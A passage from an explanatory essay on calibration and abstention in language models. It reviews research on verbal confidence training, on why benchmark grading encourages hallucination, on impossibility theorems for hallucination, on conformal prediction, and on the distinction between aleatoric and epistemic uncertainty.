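*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports the same difficulty with a different method. Its author, Jon-Paul Cacioli, had Google's Gemma 3 4B answer each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times and counted the right answers. Cacioli then trained the model to give its usual answer with a confidence based on that count, from 5% if none were right to 95% if all ten were. Cacioli preregistered the plan, including a rule for when to stop.

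The plan was to train only on questions whose most common answer was right, so that the model wouldn't learn falsehoods. This left 1,107 questions, nearly all with a confidence target close to 95%, and the model learned to give 95% as its confidence. Its resolution fell from 0.554 to 0.509, its accuracy fell by 7.6 points, and the trial ended under its stopping rule.

Cacioli then put the other 893 questions back. Resolution on new trivia questions rose to 0.774, better than the 0.701 from token probabilities. A control model trained on the same confidence numbers in shuffled order stayed at 0.501, so practice with the format can't explain the gain. Accuracy fell again, by 7.5 points, perhaps because the model had now practised many wrong answers.

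The rescued model gave either 5% or 95% almost every time. Its 95% answers were right 77% of the time and its 5% answers 22% of the time, errors of 18 and 17 points. This is nearly the reverse of what happened to respondent A and the Canadian analysts. The model learned to separate good answers from bad ones but used the wrong numbers, and relabelling the two groups "77%" and "22%" would correct the numbers on similar questions. On a multiple-choice test in other subjects, resolution improved only from 0.535 to 0.616. The rescue was exploratory and involved one small model, so it needs replication. The explanation for the original failure is more secure, because a model can't learn when to use 5% from examples that all use 95%.

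### Confident errors and trained hedges

Users care less about average calibration error than about being told something false with great confidence. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with the same reward as RLCR, which is $2q-q^2$ for a right answer and $-q^2$ for a wrong one, where $q$ is the model's stated confidence. Accuracy hardly changed, from 34.5% to 35.8%, while the ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049. The share of errors made with more than 70% confidence, which they call strictly "epistemic", fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

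The label "epistemic" is unfortunate because it normally describes uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge, and an error due to ignorance is still due to ignorance when the model states a lower confidence. Guo and colleagues also say that a language model sorted the errors by reading the reasoning and ignoring the stated confidence, which is a different definition. The sharp drop makes most sense as a change in how confident the model was when it was wrong.

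A model that is right only 36% of the time could achieve that drop by always saying "36%", but its Brier score would then be 0.23. The trained model scored 0.166, so it did more than that. By Murphy's decomposition, its resolution term must be at least 0.06, which is two-thirds of what respondent B achieved with 90% and 30%.

Guo and colleagues also trained a model to hedge while it was still reasoning, by writing a special marker whenever it reached a doubtful step. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it. A wrong answer lost 2 points without the marker and earned 0 with it. If the chance of being right is $p$, the expected reward is $7p-2$ without the marker and $3.5p$ with it, so using the marker gives a higher expected reward when $p$ is below about 57%. The reward therefore gives this hedge a fairly exact meaning, unlike "probably" or "I think".

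Across six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers that came with the marker rose from 38% to 59%, so more than two-fifths still came without any warning. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but the untrained model had failed to write a proper final answer 41% of the time, so some of that gain probably came from learning to give one. Unlike a number at the end, a marker in the middle of the reasoning can prompt a search for more information before the model settles on an answer.

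Researchers have also trained models to hedge in ordinary words, and Damani and colleagues mention two approaches. Sabrina Mielke and colleagues (2022) used a probe to estimate whether an answer was right and trained a model to word its response to fit the estimate. Elias Stengel-Eskin, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal (2024) rewarded a model according to how confident a listener took it to be. In that approach, a hedge is right if it gives the listener the right impression. This directly addresses the problem that people interpret "likely" differently, but only to the extent that the listener used in training resembles the eventual reader.

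### What models learn about their own accuracy

These experiments show that confidence improves, but they don't show what the model uses to judge its answers. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) investigated this in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*. They trained ten small models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability each model would give to the right option. The questions covered general science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test topics never appeared in training. A probe read the prediction from the model's activations, so the model didn't have to put it into words.

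The models' stated confidence had a correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy before training, compared with 0.73 for the probe's predictions after training. Part of that difference may come from using a probe instead of stated numbers, but what the predictions tracked matters more.

Yax and colleagues compared two possibilities. One is accuracy. The other is consistency, or how strongly the model favours a single option, right or wrong. With $M$ options and an entropy of $H$ over them, they define it as

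$$1-\frac{H}{\ln M}.$$

Suppose a model gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others. Its consistency is 0.88 whether or not the favoured option is right. If that option is right, the model's accuracy is 0.97 and high confidence is appropriate. If it is wrong, the model's accuracy is 0.01.

The predictions of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency on the arithmetic questions, but they followed consistency (0.94) more closely than accuracy (0.81) on the medical questions. Its medical predictions never fell below 25%, the success rate of guessing, although its accuracy was lower than that on many questions because it reliably chose the same wrong option. It was very confident about many of these questions.

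The results seem to differ because the arithmetic test questions were closer to the training questions than the medical ones were. The arithmetic "topics" were difficulty levels, and the test level lay between levels the model had trained on, whereas the medical topics were distinct from one another. When Yax and colleagues tested the arithmetic-trained models on science and medicine, the models' predictions also followed consistency more than accuracy. Across all 38,581 test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the closer the prediction was to consistency. The models also learned to follow consistency early in training, and accuracy only later.

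So the models seem to have learned two things. One is a record of how well they do on particular kinds of question, much like the targets that Lin, Hilton and Evans gave GPT-3. This record is accurate but doesn't help with new subjects. The other is a way of judging how settled their own answer is, which works on any subject but can't detect an error that the model makes consistently. People may be similar. A 2021 study by Baptiste Caziot and Pascal Mamassian, cited by Yax and colleagues, found that people's confidence in what they had seen followed their consistency more closely than their accuracy.

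The models in the study answered without reasoning first, and a model that works through a problem might notice a mistake it would otherwise miss. The difference between the two correlations was also modest on most unfamiliar questions, so consistency was still a useful guide to accuracy.

### A general skill or a local correction

The same distinction helps explain RLCR's results. When the model moved from HotpotQA to unfamiliar tasks, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.21, but its resolution hardly changed, from 0.69 to 0.68. It could still rank its answers about as well as before, but its stated confidence no longer matched its accuracy. We would expect this if the ranking came from something like consistency, which works on any task, and the confidence levels came from experience with HotpotQA. The pattern isn't perfect, since the resolution of a model trained on mathematics fell from 0.67 to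 0.60 on other subjects. But the resolution of a separate model trained to rate the answers fell slightly more, from 0.66 to 0.58, perhaps because it had no access to the first model's internal signals.

Matching stated confidence to accuracy is therefore a local correction, while ranking answers by how likely they are to be right is closer to a general skill. Most calibration training in people seems to have taught the correction. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's volunteers learned nearly all they would learn from one round of feedback, and the Canadian analysts lowered their confidence even where it was already too low. The Good Judgment Project is the best candidate for having taught something general, but its results also came from people who kept receiving new questions and outcomes.

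A wrong confidence scale is easy to correct when outcomes are available. A hospital that wants to use a trained model on a new kind of question could check 100 of the model's answers and compare the results with its stated confidence. This would estimate the model's overall accuracy to within about 10 points, which is enough to correct a gap of 21. Rescaling the stated confidence would do little about errors the model makes consistently and with high confidence, because they would stay near the top when answers are ranked by confidence. Finding those errors takes evidence from outside the model, such as a reference work or a test result.

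## Declining to answer, and the errors that remain

A person or model that can't check a doubtful answer against outside evidence can still decline to give it. Abstaining keeps a guess from passing as knowledge, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty, because whoever asked still lacks the answer. When to abstain depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

### The threshold rule

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is a number between 0 and 1. If the chance of being right is $p$, answering has an expected score of

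$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}.$$

This is positive exactly when $p>t$, so the best policy is to answer above that threshold and abstain below it. The threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 point, 75% for 3 points, and 90% for 9 points.

"I don't know" isn't always worth 0. If it is worth $a$ points and a wrong answer loses $L$ points, the confidence threshold for answering becomes $(a+L)/(1+L)$. If the person asking can easily phone a pharmacist, "I don't know" might be worth half a point, which raises the threshold to 75% when $L = 1$. In an emergency with nobody else to ask, it might lose half a point, which lowers the threshold to 25% for the same $L$.

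Respondent B, who had 90% confidence in half of the answers and 30% in the rest, does best by giving only the 90% answers when the threshold is between those two numbers. Errors then fall from 40% to 10% of the answers given, but B withholds 15 right answers along with 35 wrong ones. With a penalty of 1 point, B's total rises from 20 points to 40. Respondent A, who had 60% confidence in every answer, can only answer all the questions or none. Respondent C, who had 95% confidence in every answer, would answer every question even at a threshold of 90%, and would score −300.

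A test at one threshold reveals only whether a model's confidence is above or below it, but tests at many thresholds reveal more. Let a right answer earn 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention $t$, which leaves the threshold where it was. If a model with confidence $q$ answers whenever $q>t$, its average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is

$$\tfrac12\left[1+y-(q-y)^2\right],$$

where $y$ is 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Apart from the constants, this is the reward that Damani and colleagues used to train models to state honest confidence. Learning when to abstain, at every level of stakes, is therefore the same problem as learning to report a calibrated number.

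### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

Most tests have no penalty for errors, which puts the threshold at 0. Answering then has an expected score of $p$ and abstaining scores 0, so a guess never scores less than abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this helps explain why chatbots still "hallucinate", or state plausible falsehoods, after training meant to stop them. Developers select models partly by their benchmark scores, and nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model marks replies to real users out of ten. Under the marking instructions, "I don't know" could score 3 or 4, and a fair reply with factual errors could score 5 or 6.

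*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, the version published in *Nature*) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but with a penalty of 1 point per error, it scores −56 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini scores −5. When the researchers told both models to guess whenever they were unsure, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy had been due to declining to answer, not to having less knowledge.

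Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to state the penalty for wrong answers in each question. A model can then do best under any penalty by answering when its confidence exceeds the stated threshold. If the penalty is hidden, models can't adapt to it, so a cautious model does best under some penalties and a bold one under others.

The point about scores is beyond dispute, but how much benchmarks shape the models is less certain. Kalai and colleagues didn't train models under the two kinds of grading and compare them. The best evidence that grading shapes models comes from training experiments such as Damani and colleagues', in which a right-or-wrong reward left a model almost fully confident in everything. Kalai and colleagues also concede that real users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a model that abstains well on a test that states one would still have to judge the stakes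 for itself in ordinary use. Some users may not welcome a model that abstains. In experiments that Nirman, Weizman and Azaria reported in 2024, many people preferred a confident falsehood to an admission of ignorance.

### How well leading models abstain

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models on SimpleQA, with and without a check in which the model answers twice, judges whether the answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The percentages below are calculated from rounded published scores, so they may be off by a point or two.

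| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Errors among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 28% |
| Gemini 3 Pro with check | 61% | 9% | 30% | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 47% |
| GPT-5 with check | 42% | 14% | 44% | 25% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 49% |
| Grok 4 with check | 36% | 15% | 49% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with check | 34% | 20% | 46% | 37% |

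Without the check, only Claude Opus 4.5 declined often, yet 45% of the answers it did give were wrong, about the same as for GPT-5 and Grok 4. The check was worth using for most of the penalties on wrong answers. With it, GPT-5 gave 7 fewer right answers and 30 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions. But the check lowered every model's accuracy, which is the usual score, so a developer who cared about that score would leave it out. Most of the remaining errors were ones the model made twice.

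Stating a penalty of 1 point in the question made the models more careful. GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 per question, and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero unless they used the check, so they would have done better by never answering. Newer models have since replaced all four.

SimpleQA questions all have answers, but AbstentionBench, which Polina Kirichenko and colleagues introduced in 2025, includes some that don't. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) used 8,220 of its prompts, 44.7% of them unanswerable, and lists six reasons why a question may have no answer. The question may omit a fact that the answer depends on, rest on a false premise, have several possible meanings, ask for an opinion, ask about something nobody knows, or ask about something that has changed since the model's training. "I don't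 know" is a poor reply to some of these, because a model should correct a false premise and ask the user to clarify an ambiguous question.

According to *PhantomBench* (2026), *AbstentionBench* found that training models to reason made them worse at declining to answer. *PhantomBench* tests models on made-up concepts and finds that their responses reliably indicate how they handle rare real ones. This makes testing easier, because testers don't have to work out which real facts a model has failed to learn.

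### Why matching text produces errors

Before developers train a chatbot to be helpful, they train a "base model" to match the distribution of a huge collection of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this stage produces errors even if the text contains none.

Divide the plausible texts into a set $V$ of valid ones, which includes "I don't know", and a set $E$ of false ones. Let $p$ be the distribution that the training texts come from, which gives $E$ no probability, and let $\hat p$ be the model's distribution. The model's error rate is $\hat p(E)$. Now use the model as a judge of validity. Half of the items it judges come from $p$ and half are false texts picked at random. The judge accepts a text if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of false texts. If $\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$ is the share of items it misjudges, then

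$$\hat p(E)\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta .$$

The last term, $\delta$, is the gap between the total probability that $\hat p$ and $p$ give to the accepted texts.

The proof treats accepted and rejected texts separately. Each false text that the judge accepts adds $1/(2|E|)$ to the judge's error rate but more than $1/|E|$ to the model's, which is at least twice as much. The total probability that the model gives to rejected texts is within $\delta$ of the total that $p$ gives them. At most $|V|$ of these texts are valid, and the model gives each a probability of at most $1/|E|$, so valid texts account for only a little of the model's total and the rest goes to false ones.

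To see how the inequality works, suppose that texts like those in the training data give one woman's birthday correctly 60% of the time and say "I don't know" 40% of the time, but the date never appeared in the texts the model saw. A model that matches this mixture says "I don't know" 40% of the time and spreads the other 60% over 365 dates. The judge accepts "I don't know" and rejects every date, including the right one, so it misjudges 30% of items. With 364 wrong dates and $\delta=0$, the bound is $0.6-2/364$, or 59.5%, and the model's actual error rate is 59.8%. The model makes these errors despite the admissions of ignorance in the training text because it copies how often people admit ignorance but not when they do.

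A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors. This is consistent with the bound because the model gives the accepted reply a probability of 100%, while the training distribution gives it 40%. $\delta$ is therefore 0.6, which makes the bound's right-hand side negative.

In this literature, a model is "calibrated" when $\delta$, or some similar measure of how far it departs from the distribution of text, is small, whether or not its stated confidence matches its accuracy. The model that guesses dates is calibrated in this sense, and its stated confidence would also match its accuracy if it added "I have a 1 in 365 chance of being right" to each date. The model that always abstains fits the text badly but never misleads anyone about what it knows. So the result doesn't show that a model with honest stated confidence must assert falsehoods.

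### Facts that appear only once

In the 1940s, Alan Turing found a way to estimate how much of a population a sample has missed, and the same method can estimate the minimum error rate of a base model on some kinds of facts. If 20 of 100 birds in a survey each belong to a species seen only once, the next bird has about a 20% chance of belonging to a new species. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, first applied this method to language models. They considered arbitrary facts that nobody can work out from other facts, such as who ate what for lunch last Tuesday. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The errors need not involve those birthdays, which are used only to estimate how many birthdays are missing from the text.

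Kalai and Vempala's version had no questions and no option to abstain, and the 2025 paper added both. With $N$ training examples and a share $s$ of facts seen once, it proves that the error rate is, with at least 99% probability, no lower than

$$s-\frac{2}{|E|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta ,$$

where $|E|$ is now the number of wrong answers to each question. "At least 20%" is therefore an approximation for large collections. With a million examples, the third term still takes 12 points off the guarantee. With 100 million, it takes off 1.5.

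The bound doesn't predict errors on facts that recur often, such as the capitals of countries, which models rarely get wrong. It doesn't explain invented references either. Authors, libraries and websites repeat the title of a published book many times, so Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to make titles up. They suspect that models store such facts poorly, a problem that a better design or access to a database could correct.

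Could a model avoid errors by giving up calibration? Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that this isn't enough. They say a model "innovates" if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data. Suppose at most $K$ statements are true, $|U|$ statements are absent from the training data, and the training data give no clue as to which of those are true. Then, for any $\epsilon$ between $K/|U|$ and 1, there is a probability of at least $1-\epsilon$ that the model's rate of false statements is at least

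$$\left(1-\frac{K}{\epsilon\,|U|}\right)\times(\text{rate of new statements}).$$

With 1,000 true statements, 10 million unseen ones and $\epsilon=0.01$, at least 99% of the model's new statements will be false. The formula includes neither calibration nor the amount of training data. In this setting, a model avoids errors only by repeating what it has seen, which can include "I don't know".

The assumption that nothing distinguishes unseen truths from unseen falsehoods is reasonable for birthdays but fails wherever facts follow rules. A model that has learned arithmetic can correctly state a sum it never saw, which is why Kalai and Vempala had set such facts aside. Das and Srivastava tested Kalai and Vempala's idea on very simple models that predict the next word of a customer review from the previous few words. The share of new sentences closely tracked the share that judges didn't recognise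 as reviews. These models can't reason at all, so the result provides little evidence about models that can.

### Are errors inevitable?

Kalai and colleagues argue that a language model can avoid hallucinating by declining to answer. They describe a system that answers using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, says "I don't know" to everything else, and so never hallucinates. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary for general readers, says that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer, but that hallucination is not inevitable, because models can abstain. Some researchers have concluded that no language model could ever stop hallucinating, but their arguments depend on premises that leave out abstention or define hallucination differently.

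**Computability.** Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, adapt Georg Cantor's proof that some infinite sets are larger than others. They list all the models in some family and all possible questions, then choose the correct answers so that the first model gets the first question wrong, the second model gets the second wrong, and so on. Every model is then wrong at least once. Pairing each model with infinitely many questions makes it wrong infinitely often.

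The proof is valid, but it defines the correct answers so that every model gets some wrong. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), which repeats the argument, acknowledges that the argument needs a truth defined from outside the set of models. Much like the no-free-lunch theorems, the proof shows that no model is right in every possible world, but not that a model must be wrong about chemistry or French history in this one. The proof also counts any reply that differs from the correct answer as a hallucination, so it treats "I don't know" the same as a fabrication.

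A model can make infinitely many errors and still be wrong only rarely. For example, a model that is wrong about one string of each length errs infinitely often, but it is wrong about only one of the 141 trillion strings of ten letters. Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove a stronger version of the impossibility theorem, in which there is a single truth about which every model errs infinitely often. They also show that enough good training data can make the probability of an error negligible.

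Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, considers systems that may answer "yes", "no" or "abstain". Such a system can avoid all errors by always abstaining, so the question is how much it can answer without ever being wrong. For a formal theory of ordinary arithmetic, no program that always halts can say "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every disprovable one. A program that is never wrong must therefore abstain on some questions that the theory settles. If the theory has addition but no multiplication, a program can answer every question correctly. The result limits how much a system can answer in certain formal domains, and Imamura points out that it has no bearing on how often a deployed chatbot errs.

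Alexander Bastounis and colleagues reached a related conclusion in 2024 about systems that reason consistently, which roughly means answering equivalent versions of a question in the same way. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) explains that such a system must be wrong infinitely often on some classes of problem if it always answers, and that it can be trustworthy only if it computes when to say "I don't know". *The Missing "I Don't Know"* doesn't apply their theorem directly to current language models, because nobody has shown that they are consistent in this sense.

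**Conflict between a model's parts.** *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) treats the parts of a model as bidders in an auction, each with some knowledge and each trying to influence the answer. When the parts compete over the same fact, no way of combining them can meet four conditions at once: the parts report truthfully, every relevant part participates, the answer is the best that the available knowledge supports, and the result contains no more confidence than the parts supplied.

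The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Karpowicz states that it doesn't apply to every model or every question, and that it establishes excess confidence, not falsehood. The measured excess also depends on how an analyst divides the model into parts, so a different division changes it even when the output stays the same. Extra confidence can also be justified. If two independent witnesses are each right 70% of the time and agree on a yes-or-no question that began at even odds, the rational credence is 84%, higher than either witness alone would justify.

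Karpowicz's own example shows that the theorem is little obstacle to honest answers. A model asked about the outcome of trade talks could reply that two countries were negotiating an agreement but that it has no information about how the talks ended. This reply is true and includes all the relevant information the model has, though Karpowicz counts it as a sacrifice because users may find it unsatisfying.

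In 2024, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan asked whether a program that sees only valid examples from an unknown language can learn to produce new valid ones. Earlier work had shown that the program can't always identify the language. They proved that it can still reach a point after which everything it produces is valid, but its output becomes less varied. Suppose the examples so far are 4, 8, 12 and 16, and the language is either the even numbers or the multiples of four. If the program produces only multiples of four, its output will be valid in both cases, but it will leave out 6 and 10 if the language is the even numbers.

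More examples may not resolve the dilemma for more complicated families of languages. Alkis Kalavasis, Anay Mehrotra and Grigoris Velegkas proved in 2025 that, for broad classes of languages, a program that goes beyond its examples must either produce some invalid output or fail to cover all valid output. A program that only leaves out valid output makes no errors, and its gaps resemble abstentions. The theorem assumes that the program never learns which outputs are wrong. Karpowicz cites a 2025 result by Amin Karbasi and colleagues on a related problem, that automatically detecting hallucinations is impossible from correct examples alone but possible when experts also label incorrect ones.

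**Certainty and scope.** Floridi, in *A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope*, proposes a general law. A system's certainty $C$ is 1 minus its highest chance of error on any input. Its scope $S$ is the length of the shortest computer program that describes its possible inputs, plus the same for its outputs. Floridi conjectures that, for every "sufficiently expressive" system,

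$$C\times S\le k,$$

where $k$ is a constant below 1. A calculator can be certain because its scope is small, while a chatbot has a vast scope and must sometimes err.

The formula doesn't capture this appealing intuition. Program lengths are whole numbers of bits, so a system with any scope has $S\ge1$, and the formula rules out perfect certainty even for the calculator. Floridi could reply that a calculator isn't sufficiently expressive, but a program that looks up phone numbers in a stored directory of a million entries is a larger counterexample. It can be provably correct on every entry, so $C=1$. Its scope is also enormous, because the numbers follow no pattern and only a very long program can describe them. By contrast, a few lines of code can describe "all texts of up to a million characters", so a chatbot that accepts any text may have less input scope than the directory.

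The definition of certainty is also a problem because it depends on the worst input. A chatbot that always gets one question wrong has $C=0$ and satisfies the inequality no matter how reliable it is on other questions. And if "I don't know" counts as a correct reply to a question the system can't answer, Kalai and colleagues' database with a calculator accepts any question and has perfect certainty.

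Floridi presents the conjecture as open and expects that, if it survives, it will be as a pattern in practice, not a theorem. He thanks Alberto Messina for finding errors in an earlier formalisation, and reports Messina's view that Claude Shannon's measure of information would work better than program length. A repaired version would probably have to measure how many questions a system answers and how often those answers are wrong, the trade-off that abstention already makes explicit. Floridi's practical advice, which doesn't depend on the formula, is to put a small verified component, such as a car's braking controller, in charge of what must not fail and let less reliable components handle the rest.

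### Conformal prediction and guarantees on average

Despite these results, a system can keep its error rate low by answering selectively. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the 1990s onwards, can guarantee a low error rate this way even if the model's own confidence is badly calibrated.

Suppose a hospital has a model that gives each possible diagnosis a probability. The "strangeness" of a diagnosis is 1 minus that probability. The hospital takes 99 past patients whose diagnoses it knows, records the strangeness of each correct diagnosis, and sorts the 99 numbers from lowest to highest. The 90th number becomes the cut-off. For a new patient, the system lists every diagnosis whose strangeness is no higher than the cut-off.

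If the new patient is exchangeable with the other 99, meaning that all orderings of the 100 patients were equally likely, the strangeness of the new patient's correct diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It falls in the first 90 places with 90% probability, so the list contains the correct diagnosis with at least that probability. This guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but the lists will be long. The system can give a diagnosis when the list has one entry and refer the patient to a specialist otherwise. In 2024, Yasin Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues adapted the method to decide when a language model should abstain.

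The 90% is an average, so the rate can be much lower for some patients. If 80% of patients have common conditions and the list always includes their diagnosis, the guarantee still holds when the list includes the right diagnosis for only half of the patients with rare conditions. The guarantee also doesn't apply separately to the cases the system chooses to answer. Suppose the system gives a diagnosis only when the list has one entry, which happens for 40 of 100 patients. On average, up to 10 of the 100 lists can omit the right diagnosis, and if all 10 are among those 40, a quarter of the diagnoses the system gives are wrong.

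The 90% is also an average over possible sets of past patients. With 99 past patients, the share of future lists that include the correct diagnosis will typically be 90%, give or take 3 points, depending on which patients the hospital used. If a new disease arrives or the hospital starts treating a different population, the patients are no longer exchangeable and the guarantee fails.

The hospital could calculate separate cut-offs for common and rare conditions, or for younger and older patients, and get a guarantee for each group. It would have to define the groups from what it knows before the diagnosis and find enough past patients for each. However small the groups, a patient will still differ from the others in ways that might matter, like Ramsey's toadstools. If no two cases are exactly alike, and nothing is known about how closely the outcomes of similar cases match, a method that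 guaranteed 90% for each individual patient would have to give lists or ranges too wide to be useful.

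## Limits set by chance, computation and self-reference

Declining to answer does not reduce the uncertainty. What would remove it depends on its source. An outcome may depend on chance, a fact may be settled but unknown, a calculation may be unfinished, or the forecast may itself change the outcome.

### Chance and ignorance

Suppose a friend tosses a coin, catches it and covers it with a hand. A sensible credence in heads is 50% both before the toss and after the catch, although after the catch, lifting the hand would show the result. Statisticians call the uncertainty before the toss aleatoric (from the Latin for dice), because it comes from chance, and the uncertainty afterwards epistemic, because it comes from ignorance.

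Whether the uncertainty in a coin toss can be reduced depends on what the predictor can measure. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) uses a coin toss as its example of aleatoric uncertainty and calls it irreducible because neither a more complex model nor more training data would reduce it, which is true of a model that learns only from the results of past tosses. Someone who can measure the toss itself can reduce the uncertainty, because a coin in flight obeys ordinary mechanics. In 2007, Persi Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery described a machine that tosses a coin so regularly that it always lands the same way up.

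Quantum events are better candidates for pure chance. On the standard account, nothing in a radioactive atom or its surroundings determines when it will decay. Some physicists defend deterministic accounts, but those don't let anyone predict the moment of decay either.

For most other events, the right probability depends on what the forecaster can observe. Dawid (1985), in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, proved that two series of forecasts must eventually agree if both are calibrated on every selection of days that a program could make without seeing the outcomes. Dawid suggests treating the agreed values as the objectively correct probabilities, but they vary with the information the forecasters use. For the covered coin, 50% is correct for someone who hasn't looked, and 0% or 100% for someone who has.

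### Whether the two kinds can be separated

Machine-learning researchers often estimate both kinds of uncertainty by training several models on the same data. Let $H(p)$ be the entropy of a forecast $p$, which is highest at 50%, and let a bar stand for the average over the models. Then

$$H(\bar p)=\underbrace{\overline{H(p)}}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{H(\bar p)-\overline{H(p)}}_{\text{epistemic}} .$$

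If two models both give rain a 50% chance, the total uncertainty is 0.69 and all of it is aleatoric. If one gives 0% and the other 100%, the average forecast is still 50% and the total is still 0.69, but all of it is epistemic, because each forecast is certain and the two conflict.

*Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) argues that existing definitions of epistemic uncertainty contradict one another. For example, if a learner has ruled out every hypothesis except "certain to happen" and "certain not to happen", epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum under the formula above, because the two remaining hypotheses make opposite predictions. Other researchers measure epistemic uncertainty by how many hypotheses remain, which would put it close to its minimum.

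Researchers also disagree about which uncertainty counts as aleatoric. If someone fits a straight line to data that follow a curve, some of the error will remain however much data they collect. One school therefore counts that error as aleatoric, while another counts it as epistemic because switching to a curve would remove it.

The line between aleatoric (irreducible) and epistemic (reducible) uncertainty can also move during a conversation. If a user asks a chatbot when the first Harry Potter film came out but doesn't name a country, knowledge of films can't settle the answer, but the chatbot can ask which country the user means. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a 2009 paper by Armen Der Kiureghian and Ove Ditlevsen, who concluded that the two labels only communicate which uncertainties a modeller intends to reduce.

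In practice, estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty are often highly correlated. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bálint Mucsányi and colleagues in which the two estimates had rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999 across a wide range of methods, meaning that they ranked inputs in almost the same order. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.91 for one model, even though it used a different method to estimate each kind. But *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* (2025), which covers video object tracking, reports a correlation of only 0.05.

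The correlation between estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty can't show whether a method works. Unusual images may be both blurrier and rarer in the training data, in which case accurate estimates would be correlated. An estimate made of pure noise would be uncorrelated with everything. Comparing the estimates with known answers is more informative, and Wizgall, Tirpitz and Seiler (2026) built 13 partly synthetic datasets for this purpose in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*. They also note that the two kinds still have no universally accepted definition, so even the known answers depend on which definition a researcher picks.

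Saying what would reduce the uncertainty is more useful to somebody deciding what to do next than naming its type. For example, "Data from more patients won't reduce this uncertainty, but a blood test might" is clearer than "this uncertainty is aleatoric".

### Chaos

Prediction can fail even when nothing happens by chance. One example is a rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1, drops the whole-number part, and repeats. Starting from 0.3, this gives 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and so on. The rule is deterministic, but each step also doubles any error in the starting number. Someone who knows that number to within one part in ten billion could be off by about 0.86 after 33 steps, so they know almost nothing about the result. Measuring the starting number ten times more precisely extends the prediction by only three or four steps.

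Systems in which small errors grow like this are chaotic. If an error of size $\varepsilon$ grows exponentially at rate $\lambda$, it reaches an unacceptable size $\Delta$ after a time

$$T=\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon} .$$

Every tenfold improvement in measurement therefore adds the same fixed amount of time, however good the measurements already are.

Weather may be harder to predict than this. In 2019, Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated that useful day-to-day forecasts for the middle latitudes reach about 10 days ahead, and that cutting the errors in the starting conditions to a tenth would extend this by up to 5 days. They also concluded that there may be a limit that even nearly perfect measurements couldn't overcome. Small disturbances in the air grow faster than large ones, so each improvement can gain less time than the one before. If the first halving of the error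 gained a day, the next half a day, the next a quarter and so on, any number of halvings would gain less than two days in total.

Chaos doesn't prevent calibration. Forecasters can run a simulation from many slightly different starting states and announce a 70% chance of rain if it rains in 70% of the runs. *Unimaginative Uncertainty* (Recht, 2026) mentions a version of this among the standard ways to produce error bars. The further ahead the runs go, the more they spread out, until the forecast is the average for the season. That forecast can still be perfectly calibrated, but it has lost its resolution because it no longer separates wet days from dry ones.

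### Facts that only calculation can settle

The 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is fixed, not a matter of chance, and can be calculated without observing anything. Someone who hasn't calculated it may still reasonably be 50% confident that it is even. This is logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows.

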